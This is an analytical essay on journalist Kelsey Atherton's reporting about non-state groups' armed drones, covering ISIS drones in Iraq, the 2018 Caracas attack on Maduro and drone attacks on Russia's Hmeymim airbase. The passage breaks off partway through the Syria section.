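# Kelsey D. Atherton on non-state groups and armed commercial drones

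## Atherton's reporting and the Islamic State's drones in Iraq

Kelsey D. Atherton is a military technology journalist in Albuquerque, New Mexico, who has reported since the 2010s on insurgents and terrorists who turn cheap drones into weapons. He became a Popular Science contributor in February 2013 and was a staff writer there from October 2016 to September 2017, according to the magazine's profile, *Kelsey D. Atherton*. He also spent two years on the staff of C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military electronics. The author's note in his *Tomorrow Wars volume 1 issue 20* (2020), part of a newsletter he produced at C4ISRNET, includes Defense News and Military Times among his outlets. The Washington think tank Brookings lists him as a guest author on its page *Kelsey Atherton*. Two of his Popular Science articles, from November 2016 and January 2017, deal with the Islamic State in Iraq.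 In 2018 he wrote for C4ISRNET about explosions in Caracas and "gimmick drones", his term for drones used mainly to draw attention to a message. Gildea (2018) announced in *C4ISRNET's Kelsey Atherton published in New York Times Magazine* that the magazine had run his article on autonomous weapons that November. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action.

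The Islamic State, or ISIS, is a jihadist organisation that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, including the northern Iraqi city of Mosul. An American-backed Iraqi offensive drove it out of Mosul in 2017. Non-state armed groups, organised forces that are not a government's military, had mostly lacked air power. Peter Layton, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the group's interest in drones to 2013. In August 2014 it published footage from a reconnaissance flight over a Syrian airbase near Raqqa that its fighters later captured. It went on to use drones to spot targets for artillery and film propaganda, but did not kill anyone with them until the autumn of 2016.

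### Bought and built aircraft

Atherton's two articles are about different kinds of drone. A commercial, or off-the-shelf, drone is a small uncrewed aircraft sold to the public, usually for photography. The common model in Iraq was the Phantom, a quadcopter (four-rotor aircraft) made by the Chinese company DJI. Users assemble a scratch-built drone themselves from parts and simple materials. Most of the scratch-built drones the Islamic State made were fixed-wing, like model aeroplanes.

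Weight limits what both quadcopters and fixed-wing drones can do. A quadcopter uses battery power just to stay in the air, and any payload, the weight it carries beyond what it needs to fly, shortens the flight. A fixed-wing drone needs less energy to stay up because its wings provide lift, so it can generally travel farther, but it cannot hover over a target.

A pilot usually steers a drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Many drones can also use waypoint navigation, flying automatically to map positions set in advance without choosing a target themselves. Jamming drowns out the radio or satellite signals a drone depends on.

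### The workshop in Ramadi

In February 2016 investigators from Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents and traces weapons in war zones, entered an abandoned drone workshop in Ramadi, west of Baghdad. The Islamic State had lost the city two weeks earlier. The organisation's paper *Islamic State's Weaponised Drones* dates the group's experiments with armed drones to February 2016 at the latest.

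Atherton interviewed one of the investigators, who asked for anonymity, for Popular Science's *What We Know About ISIS's Scratch-built Drones*, published on 6 November 2016. The investigator had found plywood fuselages, styrofoam wings, a gyroscope that a Turkish company had sold for the domestic market, and a dismantled shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missile, but no finished aircraft. The investigator took the dismantled missile as a sign that the group was looking for a warhead light enough for a drone. Conflict Armament Research was more cautious in its own report, which The Independent quoted. It wrote that the missile and drone parts together "plausibly" suggested an attempt at some form of weaponised drone.

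Atherton wrote that the workshop held no controllers, cameras or propulsion systems and few electronic components, and supposed that the group had taken any working models when it fled. The Independent's account differs somewhat, listing camera controllers and bulk supplies of basic electronic parts among the finds. Atherton may have meant the handsets used to fly drones, and may not have thought loose components worth counting. Still, the two accounts give different impressions of how close the workshop was to a working aircraft.

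Atherton's explanation for why the group built drones when anyone could buy a Phantom was endurance. Most mass-produced quadcopters of the time flew for up to about 20 minutes on a full charge, and less with a load, whereas a light fixed-wing aircraft might cover longer distances. This was Atherton's own reasoning. The investigator had said only that the drones looked scratch-built, and had named payload weight, range and target identification as the problems the group still had to solve. Atherton's reasoning was reasonable as far as it went, and later research also found that fixed-wing drones suited longer flights. But the Islamic State's most effective drone weapon turned out to be the commercial quadcopter, despite its short battery life, because on a front line that ran through city streets, 20 minutes was often enough and hovering mattered more than range.

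The article closes by linking the Ramadi experiments to an October 2016 incident in which an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters and injured two French commandos. According to Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova (2017), in *The Islamic State's Drone Documents*, Kurdish forces brought the drone down and took it back to their base, where a bomb hidden inside exploded as they inspected it. The three researchers expected this kind of booby trap to work only occasionally. Nobody has tied that drone to the Ramadi workshop, so Atherton's sentence about research reaching "deadly fruition" is a plausible guess about the programme as a whole.

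### Quadcopters over Mosul

By January 2017 the group had begun dropping munitions from drones. Atherton's second article, *ISIS is dropping bombs with drones in Iraq*, published in Popular Science, describes commercial quadcopters that the group had adapted to carry grenade-sized payloads. Iraqi forces had captured them around Mosul and shown them to their American advisers. Atherton took the central description from a Military Times interview with Col. Brett Sylvia, who commanded an American advisory mission in Iraq. Sylvia described a very small, short-range quadcopter that "drops a small munition in a somewhat imprecise manner" and said it targeted front-line Iraqi troops.

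Atherton judged that the anti-drone weapons the American advisers already had would probably be sufficient, since the drones were ordinary commercial models. His example was the Drone Defender, a gun-shaped jammer from the research company Battelle. Observers had spotted it in Iraq the previous summer, and the market for such devices was growing.

Atherton also argued that dropping bombs was a small part of what the group did with drones, and probably not the deadliest. The group also used them as scouts, explosive decoys and single-use weapons. A small drone could carry at most a few pounds of explosive, while a car bomb could carry thousands. Someone watching through a drone's camera could guide the car bomb's driver to where the explosion would do the most harm.

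### Whether the jammers were enough

The claim about jammers has held up less well. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found that the group's bombing campaign outpaced the defences against it. In January 2017, the month of Atherton's article, a representative of the American-led coalition reported about one Islamic State drone a day. The number then rose sharply. Gen. Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, recalled a day early that year with 70 drones in the air over 24 hours, 12 of them overhead at one point. Thomas said that the Iraqi effort had nearly come to a "screeching halt" and that the only available response was small arms fire.

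Rassler puts the peak in the spring of 2017, with between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. That range calls for some caution because its source articles date from February, before the peak, and drew on what the group itself had published. In *Killer toys*, Waters (2018) counted a little over 200 attacks in all of 2017, but only those for which the Islamic State had released pictures or video, which leaves out the failures. Although neither figure is a full record, both indicate a campaign that continued for months after Atherton had judged the existing equipment adequate.

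There were jammers in Iraq, but the soldiers under attack had only rifles to fire at the drones, probably because other forces held the jammers. Atherton wrote of weapons "on hand with the American advisors", while in Sylvia's account the people under attack were Iraqi soldiers at the front. Rassler adds that a device someone has to aim is useful only if that person notices the drone, and residents of Mosul reported that they could neither see nor hear some of the drones. Automatic systems that detect and disable drones protect only the places where they are installed.

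None of this refutes Atherton's narrow technical point that the Drone Defender could bring down some models. Rassler also calls devices of this type useful, though neither writer gives a count of drones that jammers stopped in Mosul. The mistake was to conclude that the devices on hand were sufficient, which also depended on how many there were, who held them and how much warning those people had. Atherton did hedge the sentence with "likely", and he wrote it when the threat was a drone a day.

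The campaign eventually collapsed. By late September 2017, reported sightings were down to seven for the month. Rassler gives much of the credit to attacks on the people and places behind the drones. That summer American aircraft destroyed depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders whom officials held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. The group was also losing its cities. DJI programmed no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria into its drones' software, though Rassler doubts that such measures were foolproof. The Pentagon had also started a $700 million crash programme to find better defences, which casts doubt on the idea that it already had enough of them.

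### How the group got its drones

The Islamic State bought drones systematically and could replace those lost to jamming. *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* introduced 21 internal papers on the drone programme, which were recovered in Mosul and released by the Combating Terrorism Center. They include acquisition lists and a four-page form for recording pre-flight and post-flight checks and the type of mission. Forms that fighters filled in during 2015 listed "bombing" as an option, at least a year before the campaign over Mosul. According to other papers from the city, the group spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment.

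Rassler counts at least 16 companies in at least seven countries that sold to the group, by combining two sets of evidence. The first comes from terrorism cases against a network around two Bangladeshi brothers, who used technology firms in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain as cover. In 2014 and 2015 the network bought from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada. The second comes from Conflict Armament Research, which traced the serial numbers of nine recovered commercial drones to seven sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. The two lists do not overlap, and Rassler infers that the group probably had several supply networks.

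The total of 16 is easy to misread. Investigators believed that the North American purchases served mainly a project to counter the sophisticated drones that the United States and others were flying over the group's territory. For the quadcopters that dropped bombs, the better evidence is the nine traced aircraft, which is a small sample, but a telling one. In several cases someone bought the drone in one country, activated its software in a second and flew it in a third. One that an Indian website sold in August 2016 showed an activation in the United Kingdom that November, and investigators found it in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq, soon afterwards. (The activation record need not reveal where the buyer really was.)

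Most of the sellers may not have known who their customer was. Damien Spleeters, who ran Conflict Armament Research's work in Iraq and Syria, argued that governments would keep targeting one invention and one operator after another unless they dealt with how the material was sourced. Atherton's Mosul article treats the drones' commercial origin as a weakness because it made them easy to jam, but that origin also made them easy to replace.

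### Small bombs and car bombs

Atherton's sense of proportion about casualties holds up well. Rassler reports that military officials believed the group's drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people in all, and he adds that shrapnel injured dozens more. The number of injured looks too low. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital alone was receiving at least ten patients a day with wounds from drone attacks, which would add up to dozens in a single week. The estimate of deaths may also be incomplete, since nobody seems to have kept a systematic count of civilians.

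Even several times that toll would be small compared with the toll from the group's suicide attacks. Its news agency, Amaq, claimed 120 suicide attacks in the first month of the battle for Mosul, according to a tally in Long War Journal's *Pentagon: More than 60 vehicle bombs destroyed during Mosul offensive*. That number is propaganda, and it covers more than car bombs. But Waters, a former infantry officer who studied the group's footage, writes of hundreds of suicide car bombs during the battle.

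The Islamic State used drones to guide some of its car bombs in Mosul. Layton reports for the Lowy Institute that when Iraqi forces blocked the main streets with rubble and wrecks, the group's navigators used live video from quadcopters to direct drivers, by radio or telephone, through the narrow side streets around the roadblocks. *Defeat by Annihilation*, the Combating Terrorism Center's April 2017 study of the battle, describes this pairing of drones and car bombs as one of the group's innovations in defending the inner city.

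Atherton compared the few pounds of explosive a drone could carry with the thousands of pounds in a car bomb, but the car bomb would have been devastating even without a drone to guide it. Nobody has measured how much deadlier guided car bombs were than unguided ones. Many of the drones over car-bomb attacks were filming for propaganda, and the videos do not always show whether they were also guiding the cars. It is safe to say that car bombs killed far more people than drone bombs did. Guiding car bombs was probably the deadliest use of drones, given how few people the drone bombs killed, but this is an inference.

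A bomb's weight is also a poor guide to its effect. In October 2017 the Islamic State attacked a Syrian government ammunition depot in Deir ez-Zor with two small drones and two small munitions, which set off the stored ammunition. Waters uses the case to argue that a small bomb in exactly the right place can have strategic effects. A year earlier, he had told Motherboard, for *The Islamic State Conducted Hundreds of Drone Strikes* (2017), that the capability "doesn't change anything strategically", although it forced soldiers to watch the sky as well as the ground. Deir ez-Zor was a single spectacular success, and his earlier remark better describes the drones' usual effect. Layton takes a position between the two, judging that each attack did limited damage but that constant harassment wore down morale and slowed the recapture of Mosul.

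Accounts also differ on accuracy. Sylvia called the drops somewhat imprecise, while Waters found them impressively accurate, with bombs falling through the open hatches of vehicles, though he was watching videos from which the group had cut its misses. They may both be right, since Sylvia was describing the first weeks and the group learned quickly. Conflict Armament Research found technical variations among the devices it recovered in Mosul and took these as further evidence that the group habitually tested weapons in the field and refined them quickly.

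The two uses are hard to separate in one attack that Waters describes. A drone dropped a munition on a group of Iraqi soldiers and appeared to wound several. An Iraqi military vehicle backed up, presumably to help them, and a car bomb drove into it while the soldiers inside were distracted. If attacks were classified by their explosives alone, this one would count as a car bombing.

No one has the figures to settle Atherton's other point, that dropping bombs was only a small part of how the group used drones. Scouting flights leave few traces, whereas the group advertised its strikes. The busy day Thomas described weakly supports Atherton's point, if Layton is right that the 12 drones overhead were the armed ones among the 70.

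### How far the practice has spread

Atherton remarked in passing in January 2017 that the Islamic State was probably not the first to drop grenades from small drones, and that many violent groups were working on the same thing. Later events have supported this remark more than anything else in the two articles. Iraqi government units were copying the method within months. In October 2017 Mexican police arrested four men who had a rifle and a commercial drone fitted with a bomb, in a region that several drug cartels were contesting.

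ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, gives the current count in *What's driving conflict today* (2025), published that December. It reports that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year, including Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS, 2024) had put the number of non-state actors known to possess drones at just over 65. That number can hardly have grown sevenfold in 20 months, so the two institutions must be counting different things. ACLED includes gangs and militias, many of them presumably small and local. Its figure is a fair measure of how common drone use has become among armed groups, but it is not a good guide to how many organisations run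 anything like the Islamic State's programme.

Colombia shows how quickly drone attacks can increase. ACLED recorded one there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The Colombian defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333 in the same years.

The leading non-state user of drones in Africa is JNIM, an alliance linked to al-Qaeda, rather than a branch of the Islamic State. JNIM fights in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and accounts for more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years, according to ACLED data reported in The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). The Islamic State's West Africa Province has 16 recorded drone incidents since 2014, ten of them attacks. Armed groups may also no longer be following the Islamic State's example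 in Mosul. A Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026), traces the methods now appearing on the continent to the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies have used small drones on a far larger scale than the Islamic State ever did.

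## The 2018 explosions in Caracas

In August 2018, a year and a half after his article on Mosul, Atherton wrote about an attack far from any front line. On the afternoon of 4 August, two explosions interrupted a speech by Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, at a military parade in central Caracas. Live television showed Maduro looking up, startled, and dozens of soldiers running away before the broadcast cut out. Nobody died. When Atherton's article appeared three days later, no one could say with confidence who was behind the explosions, and some people still doubted that drones had caused them.

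### What happened at the parade

The government said that attackers had used two drones to try to kill President Maduro. Néstor Reverol, the interior minister, identified them as Matrice 600s, six-rotor commercial drones made by DJI, and said that each had carried about two pounds of plastic explosive. In his account, which the Washington Office on Latin America (a human rights organisation) republished, the attackers wanted one drone to explode above Maduro and the other directly in front of him. Reverol said that the military had diverted one electronically and that the other had hit an apartment building. The authorities reported seven injured soldiers and several arrests, according to the BBC's *Venezuela President Maduro survives 'drone assassination attempt'*. Maduro accused Colombia's president and people in the United States, without offering evidence, and Colombia denied involvement.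 His communications minister blamed the Venezuelan opposition.

At first there were no pictures of any drone. Three firefighters told the Associated Press anonymously that a gas tank had exploded inside an apartment, and photographs of a burning flat seemed to support this. Footage that surfaced later largely settled the question in the government's favour. Bellingcat, an investigative website that works from public material, matched the videos to particular streets and synchronised them with recordings of the speech. According to a summary by UAS Vision, a drone news site, one drone blew up above or near the parade, and a second fell beside an apartment block and exploded about 14 seconds later, 400 metres from the stage. The firefighters had found the fire in that block, and its outer wall had a neat hole in it. Bellingcat thought the second drone had very likely caused both the fire and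 the hole.

The videos could not show who had sent the drones, and Bellingcat declined to guess. A little-known group calling itself Soldiers in T-shirts claimed the attack on social media but gave no proof and did not answer reporters. Caracas Chronicles' *A Couple of Drones* (2018) describes a clip in which a young man is heard saying "We got sabotaged" after the first drone explodes, which suggests that whoever was filming had expected something else.

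John Bolton, the US national security adviser, said the next morning that the government might have faked the attack as a pretext. David Smilde of WOLA thought it too amateurish to be staged. That is not a strong argument by itself, because a government could make a staged attack look amateurish. The live broadcast is stronger evidence against staging. It showed soldiers running away, which a government trying to look triumphant is unlikely to have chosen to show.

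### Whether a small drone can kill a president

Atherton's article ran in C4ISRNET and also appeared in Defense News as *An explosion in Venezuela brings gimmick drones to the political battlefield*. He asked whether a small drone can assassinate a head of state, whether this was the first attempt, and what countermeasures exist, leaving aside the forensics and the politics. He excluded the large military drones that governments use for targeted killing, which plainly can assassinate a head of state, and the autonomous "slaughterbots" of fiction.

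Atherton worked from the Matrice 600's published figures. It cost about $5,000, a high price for a commercial drone but a low one for an assassination weapon. It could carry up to 12 pounds, fly at up to 40 miles an hour, follow a route by GPS and be controlled from at least 3.5 miles away. Atherton imagined attackers on rooftops at least two miles from their target. At 40 miles an hour, a drone covers two miles in three minutes, which he thought gave people on the ground little time to react.

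Atherton said the attack was possible in theory, but he found it "somewhat unusual" that drones able to lift 12 pounds had reportedly carried only two pounds of explosive each. He offered no explanation. The small load does not favour any one theory, since it would fit inexperienced plotters, plotters short of explosives, or a staged event in which nobody was supposed to die. The reported figure could also be wrong, since it came from the government.

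Atherton spent the rest of his answer on practical limits. High winds can upset small drones, and cities and mountains can interfere with their signals. Waypoint navigation helps, but Atherton thought an assassin might prefer to steer directly, which is difficult without practice. The pilot is also left with a remote controller, which is evidence. Many manufacturers use software to limit where, how high and how fast their drones can fly, though Atherton noted that users could get around these limits.

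Atherton never gives a plain yes or no. Based on the figures, a Matrice could reach a speaker at an outdoor event, though it might not kill them. An attempt could fail because of the limits listed, but it wouldn't necessarily. In Caracas, one of the drones reached the parade and injured soldiers but missed the president.

### Whether it was the first attempt

Atherton's answer here was a "tentative 'maybe'". As a precedent, he cited Yasuo Yamamoto, who in 2015 landed a drone carrying flares, a radiation sticker and a container of radioactive soil on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's official residence. Yamamoto's lawyers called it a political protest, and the court sentenced him to two years in prison. Atherton agreed that it was not an assassination attempt, but thought it had shown how someone more committed to violence could attempt one.

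In an earlier case that Atherton's article does not mention, a drone disrupted a public appearance by Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, in September 2013, apparently as a publicity stunt by a rival party. The German and Japanese drones were both meant to make a political point, not to kill anyone, so they fit the argument Atherton goes on to make better than they fit a history of assassination. If Caracas was a real attempt on Maduro's life, it was probably the first of its kind.

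### The market in countermeasures

Atherton described a boom in drone defences. In April 2018 the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in New York had counted 235 products for detecting, tracking or stopping drones, and new entries were arriving up to the day of publication. The Pentagon had asked for $1.5 billion for counter-drone work in its 2019 budget, about twice the cost of the crash programme it had started during the Mosul campaign. Police and federal agencies also wanted the equipment, and the Defense Department and the White House supported a bill to let them use it.

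Atherton was more careful about what the equipment could do than he had been in January 2017. He wrote that the tools "might help in a pinch" against clumsy bombers with one pilot each. Fixed installations had the weaknesses of any static defence. Rifle-shaped jammers, which hold a quadcopter in place or force it to land or retreat, had gone from demonstrations to use in National Guard training within a few years. None of this shows how often the products worked, and the count of 235 measures demand.

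Companies that sold counter-drone technology used the Caracas explosions to promote their products. Atherton reported that DroneShield, which makes jammers and detectors, was sharing news of the incident as evidence of the danger, and quoted a rival, Dedrone, calling it "a stark reminder of the power of drones as weapons". DroneShield's chief executive, Oleg Vornik, announced that "the era of drone terrorism has well and truly arrived". DJI, whose aircraft the attackers had apparently used, deplored the misuse of its products in a comment to DroneDJ for *Analysis supports claim drones were used in assassination attempt of President Maduro*. It also recommended AeroScope, its own system for identifying drones in flight.

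Bruno Oliveira Martins and Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, wrote in *A Venezuelan Incident* (2018) that such attacks are hard to prevent by technical or military means, despite the claims of the many new start-ups selling drone shields. They wanted better rules for low-altitude airspace, though such rules might not deter people willing to bomb a parade.

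### The gimmick drone

Atherton borrowed his main idea from advertising. He recalled that between 2013 and 2015, companies with no connection to aviation filmed commercials with cheap quadcopters, or used them to perform simple services awkwardly, because the press covered anything with a drone in it. The drone drew attention to a sales pitch for sunblock or a restaurant's holiday specials, and it did not have to do its job well as long as people listened to the pitch.

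He argued that Caracas had the same structure, with a mass spectacle, a drone that proved "more fireworks than firearms", and a story to sell afterwards. A new terrorist group competing with others for attention could benefit, because even a failed attack advertises a group's existence and ambition, "if not their competence". If someone repeated the attempt, the purpose might be simply to cause panic. An embattled president could also benefit, because surviving a high-tech plot would let him give a speech about triumph over adversity and use the crisis to rally supporters against the opposition.

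Atherton's conclusion concerned the effect of the explosions, so it did not depend on who had caused them. He saw Caracas more as "the beginning of bloody gimmick drones" than as "a dawning of an age of drone assassinations".

This argument is clever, but it doesn't depend on the facts of the case, which is a weakness as well as a strength. Almost any failed attack on a famous person, even one with a pistol, produces a spectacle and a story. To show that the drone was a gimmick in the same sense as the advertisements, Atherton would have to show that its main effect was publicity and that somebody was able to use that publicity.

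"That drone came after me," Maduro said, according to the Associated Press' *Venezuela's Maduro* (2018), "but there was a shield of love that always protects us." Forero and Vyas reported the story for The Wall Street Journal in *Venezuela Says Drone Attack Targeted President Maduro*. The analyst Eric Farnsworth warned at the time that Maduro could use the incident to detain opponents, and Maduro did. On the day Atherton's article appeared, intelligence agents arrested Juan Requesens, an opposition legislator, and the government later broadcast videos that it presented as his confession. His party said his captors had drugged him. By 22 August prosecutors had named 43 suspects. Requesens remained in detention for two years.

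The government had less success rallying supporters. Only a few hundred people came to a demonstration in Caracas two days after the explosions. Most were government workers, and several told reporters that they had been instructed to attend. Pictures of fleeing soldiers also hurt the effort.

The other half of Atherton's argument, about a new group making its entrance, doesn't fit the Caracas attack well. Soldiers in T-shirts got its name into the news for a few days but did little with the attention. Several other groups and individuals also claimed a part in the attack, so it did not clearly publicize any of them. Atherton's own reporting shows counter-drone companies making better use of the publicity, though he did not count them among the beneficiaries.

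### The argument for a new era

Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same event. Bernard Hudson, a former director of counterterrorism at the CIA, cited Caracas alongside a claim by the Houthis, the rebel movement that controls much of Yemen, that they had attacked Abu Dhabi's airport with a drone nine days earlier. In *Drone Attacks are Essentially Terrorism by Joystick*, first published by The Washington Post, Hudson (2018) wrote that "a new and dangerous era in non-state-sponsored terrorism clearly has begun" and that nobody was adequately prepared. The United Arab Emirates denied that the airport attack had happened, but Hudson replied that "the greater truth" was that the Houthis could easily have done it. The South China Morning Post reprinted the article under a more cautious title, *with drone attacks, the era of joystick terrorism appears to have arrived*. *Drones*, a post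 on a Duke University law blog, answers "Yes!" in its title to the question of whether a threatening new era is dawning.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argued more fully in *Approaching a “New Normal”* that the outcome in Caracas mattered less than how little the attack had required. Anyone could buy the drones and learn to fly them with modest practice, and two had come near a president at a guarded public event. States could supply better equipment to groups they sponsored. Each attempt that made the news might encourage another, which "could very well succeed".

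This reading holds whether or not Caracas was a near miss, and the drones' limitations do not refute it. They make each attempt unlikely to work, but if attempts are cheap and enough people make them, some will succeed. The institute also agreed with Atherton more than the title of its paper suggests, noting that an attack that kills few people can still achieve the psychological aim of terrorism.

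Hudson and the institute were right about the general spread of drone violence. By 2023, 91 non-state actors had launched a drone attack, up from six in 2018, according to ACLED data reported by Lawfare, a national security publication. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* makes a more recent version of the argument. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb severely damaged or destroyed dozens of Russian aircraft with drones based on commercial hardware and software, which terrorists can also get. The planning and intelligence of a state at war are harder to obtain. But most of this drone violence took place in wars, and Atherton's claim was about assassination.

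Martins and Sandvik took a position closer to Atherton's. They wrote that the Caracas explosions proved either that a small drone could be used to assassinate a politician or that some political actor thought people would believe it could. In the second case, the belief would still shape how governments and the public responded. But they did not share Atherton's doubts about feasibility and called such an attack relatively easy to plan.

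### What the organiser told CNN

In March 2019, Paton Walsh, Gallón and colleagues (2019) published *Inside the August plot to kill Maduro with drones*, a CNN investigation in which they interviewed a man who said he was one of the organisers and asked to remain anonymous. He said that a group including defectors from the Venezuelan army had bought the drones online from the United States, practised with them on a rented farm in Colombia and smuggled them into Venezuela in pieces. He said they meant to kill Maduro, and he accepted that they might have killed bystanders too. His videos show the drones, the explosives and the practice flights.

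He blamed the failure on signal blockers that protected the president. He said they had suddenly come back on and set off the explosives early.

US officials briefed on the intelligence told CNN they believed the explosions were a genuine attack that had gone wrong, which was not what Bolton had suggested in August. Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader, still suspected the government of staging the attack. The organiser also claimed to have met American officials three times afterwards, but CNN found no proof.

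Another source gives the account some support. In August 2018, a military dissident told Bloomberg that plotters had shown him videos of armed drones being tested on a Colombian farm, The New Republic reported. Maduro had said publicly that the attackers trained in Colombia, so someone inventing a story later could have borrowed that detail, but the videos would have been harder to invent. A real plot now seems much more likely than a staged one, although nearly everything reported about its planning comes from one anonymous man.

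Part of Atherton's argument still holds. He had treated a staged attack only as a possibility, so he has nothing to retract there. He had also inferred from the video and the government's account that some countermeasure was used, and the organiser agreed. But his suggestion that the attackers might have blown up a jammed drone to stop anyone recovering it now looks wrong. He had said that this was "maybe" the first such attempt. It probably was, since CNN called it the first known attempt to kill a head of state with a retail drone.

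The organiser's account counts most against the word "gimmick". If he was telling the truth, the plotters wanted to kill the president, not just create a spectacle. "Gimmick drone" can still describe what the attack achieved, but it is misleading about the attack's purpose. The account also gives some support to the other side, because it attributes the failure to a defence coming back on rather than to small drones being poor weapons. But the organiser had an obvious reason to say that he had nearly succeeded.

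### Later attacks on political leaders

Atherton predicted that drones would more often produce bloody spectacles than kill leaders. Within six months, a Houthi drone killed senior officers at a military parade in Yemen. That attack fits the prediction poorly, although the victims were soldiers in a civil war and the Houthis were not using a store-bought camera drone.

Heads of government have survived drone attacks on their homes and offices. In November 2021 a drone carrying explosives hit the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, and injured several of his guards. In October 2024 a Hezbollah drone struck Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's house in Caesarea while he was away. In August 2026 two drones attacked the office of Masrour Barzani, prime minister of Iraq's Kurdistan Region, and the home of a security chief, without causing casualties. The regional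 government said the drones came from Iranian territory, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Kurdistan Regional Government PM office attacked by suspected Iranian drone*.

These are not all the cases, but they support the sceptical half of the prediction, since the attacks reached leaders' homes and offices and the leaders survived. They give less support to the theatrical half. No group claimed the attack on Kadhimi, so nobody was using it to become known. Hezbollah was already well known, and a drone that can fly from Iran to the Kurdish capital is not a hobbyist's quadcopter. Atherton had in mind obscure groups and beleaguered presidents, but states and the forces they arm were behind, or are the main suspects in, several of the later attacks.

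The idea that a drone can work as a message has held up better than the idea that it would be a gimmick. Daily Maverick (2025), a South African news site, reports that armed groups gain psychologically from merely claiming to have drones. It quotes Maria-Louise Clausen of the Danish Institute for International Studies, who says the prestige of owning them "can itself become a primary objective".

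Leaders and newspapers have also learned to expect an attack. A drone that fell near the home of Itamar Ben-Gvir, Israel's national security minister, in July 2026 made the news even though it carried no explosives and nobody had shown that it was aimed at him (Bloemhof, 2026, *Drone falls near Ben-Gvir’s home in Kiryat Arba, no explosives found*). That November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Israel warned US of possible attack on Donald Trump using drones* (2026), Israeli officials said that their intelligence service had warned of a possible Iranian attack on President Trump with explosive drones. Although nobody had launched a drone, the warning had reportedly changed how Trump was handling talks with Iran.

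## Cheap drones against air defences in Syria and Yemen

On 15 August 2018, eight days after Atherton's article on Caracas, C4ISRNET published his article on drone attacks against Hmeymim, a heavily defended airbase on Syria's Mediterranean coast. Russian aircraft flew from there in support of Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president. Rebels and jihadists still held the province of Idlib, which Atherton put 53 miles from the base.

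### The attacks on Hmeymim

Atherton had few sources besides six reports from TASS, Russia's state news agency. TASS reported that Russian forces had destroyed two drones near Russia's Hmeymim airbase in Syria around 19 July and more on 27 and 29 July. It then reported one on 9 August, one on 11 August, two on 12 August and five on 13 August, the last in *Five militants’ drones downed near Russian airbase at Syria’s Hmeymim*. According to TASS, none caused damage or casualties. Atherton warned that governments fighting insurgents are not always open about what happened.

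Atherton noticed that Russian spokesmen nearly always said the drones had been shot down "at a safe distance" from the base, or used similar words, and never gave a figure. He suspected that the distance was less comfortable than it sounded, since insurgents kept getting drones to the base. He was right to distrust the phrase, but a press office could use it for an interception at either one mile or 20.

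An attack in January was bigger than the 13 August attack, which Atherton called the biggest. According to a Russian defence ministry statement reprinted in The War Zone's *Russia Says January 5th Attack On Its Syrian Air Base Was By* (2018), ten drones approached Hmeymim overnight and three approached a Russian naval facility at Tartus. Electronic warfare units took control of six, and Pantsir-S short-range air defence systems destroyed the other seven. Atherton's article does not mention this attack, although Russia had published photographs of the drones and several investigators had studied them.

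The six TASS reports also covered only some of that summer's attacks. On 16 August a ministry spokesman, Igor Konashenkov, told foreign journalists that the base had stopped 45 drones in a month, according to TASS's *Russia displays terrorists’ drones shot down over three days near Hmeymim*. In *Rise in drone attacks on Russian airbase in Syria*, the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a British-based monitoring group, counted 13 attacks in July and five in August. Its count of attacks would agree with Russia's count of drones if each attack involved two or three drones. The Observatory also found that the defences had brought down every drone, which is better evidence than Russia's claim of a perfect record.

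The defences may have done worse the previous winter, when an attack on New Year's Eve killed two soldiers at Hmeymim and damaged aircraft. Most reports described it as a mortar attack, but The Wall Street Journal argued that militants had used drones then too, according to *#PutinAtWar* (2018), an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank.

### Detecting a small drone

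Radar detects objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes, and a small drone's echo is faint, much like a bird's. Atherton explained that air defence radars usually filter out such echoes because operators would otherwise have to treat every flock of birds or patch of bad weather as a threat. After a man landed a gyrocopter, a very light crewed aircraft, on the lawn of the US Capitol in 2015, the North American air defence command held exercises to train its operators to find such aircraft. Officials told Congress how much clutter appears when radars are set to detect smaller objects, and most drones that insurgents can buy or build are smaller than a gyrocopter.

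Other sensors detect a drone by the sound of its motors, by its image on ordinary or infrared cameras, or by its radio signals. Their range is short, partly because sound fades into background noise and a distant drone is only a speck on a camera image. Atherton cited a 2015 survey by Sandia Labs, an American government laboratory, which found that most systems without radar reached 1.8 miles at best and many reached only about 1,100 yards. A 2017 survey found much the same limit. A range of 1.8 miles gives about three minutes' warning of a drone as fast as those in Caracas.

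The Russians said, however, that radars at the Hmeymim base had spotted the five drones on 13 August. This does not contradict Atherton, who had expected radar to struggle until a drone was close. But the two-mile limit applies to other sensors, so it does not show where the Russians first detected the drones.

### How far the drones had flown

Many amateur and commercial drones have a range of around three miles. Atherton reasoned that if the attackers could get close enough to the base to launch these, they were probably also within range for other cheap weapons, such as rockets. Yet he also reported that the attacks came from the area around Idlib, 53 miles away, which is too far for a drone with a three-mile range.

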